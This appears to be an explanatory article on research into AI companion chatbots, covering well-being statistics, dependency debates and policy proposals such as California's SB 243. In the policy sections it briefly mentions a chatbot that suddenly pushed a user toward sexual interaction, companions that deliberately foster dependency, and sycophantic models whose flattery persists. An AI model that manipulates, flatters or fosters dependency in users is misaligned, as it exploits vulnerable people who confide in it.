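Heavier use in general went with *higher* well-being. To see whether this held for companionship, the researchers added an interaction term. In the manuscript, leaving out the control variables, the fitted model is

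W = 4.57 + 0.30·I − 0.40·C − 0.31·(I × C),

where W is well-being, I is intensity of use (0 for the average user), and C is 1 for people who mainly want companionship and 0 for everyone else. For other users, each step up in intensity goes with a rise of 0.30. For companionship users the figure is 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01, or practically nothing. So the heaviest companionship users weren't doing worse than the lightest ones. They just didn't share in the higher well-being of other heavy users.

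Self-disclosure looks more worrying. The same calculation gives 0.08 for other users and −0.30 (0.08 − 0.38) for companionship users, so the people most willing to confide in a companion had clearly lower well-being. Stanford University (2026) calls this especially striking because confiding in other humans tends to have the opposite effect. But the result depends on around 133 people, the 11.8% who named companionship as their main purpose, and it was not statistically significant when the researchers used people's descriptions of their chatbot instead of their stated purpose.

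Low well-being could also be a cause of disclosure to chatbots rather than a result of it, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. People in crisis have more to confide and lower well-being to begin with. Of the chats with the most disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts.

In its summary, Stanford University also goes further than the manuscript on isolated users, reporting that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with small social networks. In the manuscript, these people had lower well-being overall, but the positive link between intensity of use and well-being was, if anything, stronger for them. The researchers also found no sign that companionship made a small network more or less harmful.

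None of this contradicts what Albrecht said. Suppose a person's well-being rises from 3 to 4 out of 7 with a companion's help, while the average user is at 5. The person is right to report an improvement, but a survey taken on one day will still show them below average. To tell whether companions help, researchers need to follow people over time or assign them to groups.

Longer studies are less reassuring than the Reddit posts. The research behind *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* covered two years. HIIT's summary of it, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, says that AI companions offer short-term comfort but may pull people away from important human relationships.

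*AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a Stanford report from September 2026, leaves open whether AI companionship helps or harms people overall. It lists reduced loneliness and practice at social skills among the possible benefits, and dependency and isolation among the harms. It describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category", which agrees with Albrecht's view that ordinary chatbots can produce these bonds. The report draws on the Character.AI study and shares its authors, so it isn't an independent check on that study. It came out of a workshop that Anthropic helped to organise.

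### The paper's policy advice

Albrecht and her five co-authors, including Pataranutaporn, want regulators to target behaviour such as deliberately creating dependency or exploiting vulnerable users, and to avoid blanket restrictions on companions. They reason that the same system can help one person and harm another, so a ban would remove real benefits and might still miss the harmful conduct. Albrecht didn't go through this position on the podcast. Concern about manipulation by companies appeared in 2.3% of posts, including one from a member whose chatbot had suddenly started pushing for sexual interaction.

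They also ask developers to find ways to preserve a companion's continuity through model updates. They favour teaching users about informed consent and the signs of a healthy relationship, perhaps through the networks of experienced members who already advise newcomers. They want people to make informed decisions without being told what kind of relationship to have.

The paper mentions California's companion-chatbot rules as a proposal, almost certainly Senate Bill 243, which became law in October 2025, a month after the preprint appeared. According to Shi and colleagues, the law requires companies to protect vulnerable users and to disclose that a chatbot is AI whenever a reasonable person might be misled. This is closer to the regulation of behaviour that the paper recommends than to a ban. Disclosure probably won't do much for members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, who already know their companions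 are AI.

Shi and colleagues consider the law's definition of a companion chatbot reasonably broad, but want it to clearly cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. This follows from Albrecht's claim that people bond with chatbots without planning to. If people get attached to general-purpose chatbots, rules for companion apps won't cover most of them. Shi and colleagues also want chatbots to notify users when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support.

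Another of their proposals, to limit what a chatbot remembers between emotionally supportive conversations, conflicts with the Reddit paper. They want the limit because memory builds familiarity and speeds up attachment. But memory is a large part of the continuity that Albrecht and her co-authors want to preserve. Maes co-authored both papers. Limiting memory for new users and protecting it for people who are already attached might reconcile the proposals, though neither paper suggests this. Continuity is also a problem when the old model was sycophantic, because it preserves the flattery.

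### Could the comfort be hiding dependence?

The most serious objection to a permissive policy is that the comfort users report may itself be a symptom of dependence. A dependent person feels better with the chatbot and dreadful without it, and will sincerely say it helps. On the podcast, Pataranutaporn (apparently) compared companions to junk food, which stops hunger without nourishing. Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who has interviewed many chatbot users, is more pessimistic. She described people's search for connection with chatbots as a "state of emergency" in which "empathy is undermined" in *ChatGPT Doesn’t Love You*, an October 2026 episode of a Slate podcast.

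Pataranutaporn and colleagues accept part of the objection. They report dependency among members and acknowledge the limits of their sample. But they reply that members explicitly reject the idea that their relationships are a pathological substitute for real ones, and that protecting people from exploitation shouldn't mean dismissing their experience. This is a good argument against contempt and bans, but it doesn't show that members' reports are accurate, because a dependent person would also reject that description.

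The rest of a person's life is more informative than their grief after an update, since people also grieve for friends who were good for them. The member with borderline personality disorder who had more energy for human friends also said they could live without the companion, which doesn't sound like dependence. Another member may have been dependent, having applied for a 13-hour shift to pay for access to an old model. The authors call for studies that follow people long enough to see whether dependency grows or fades.
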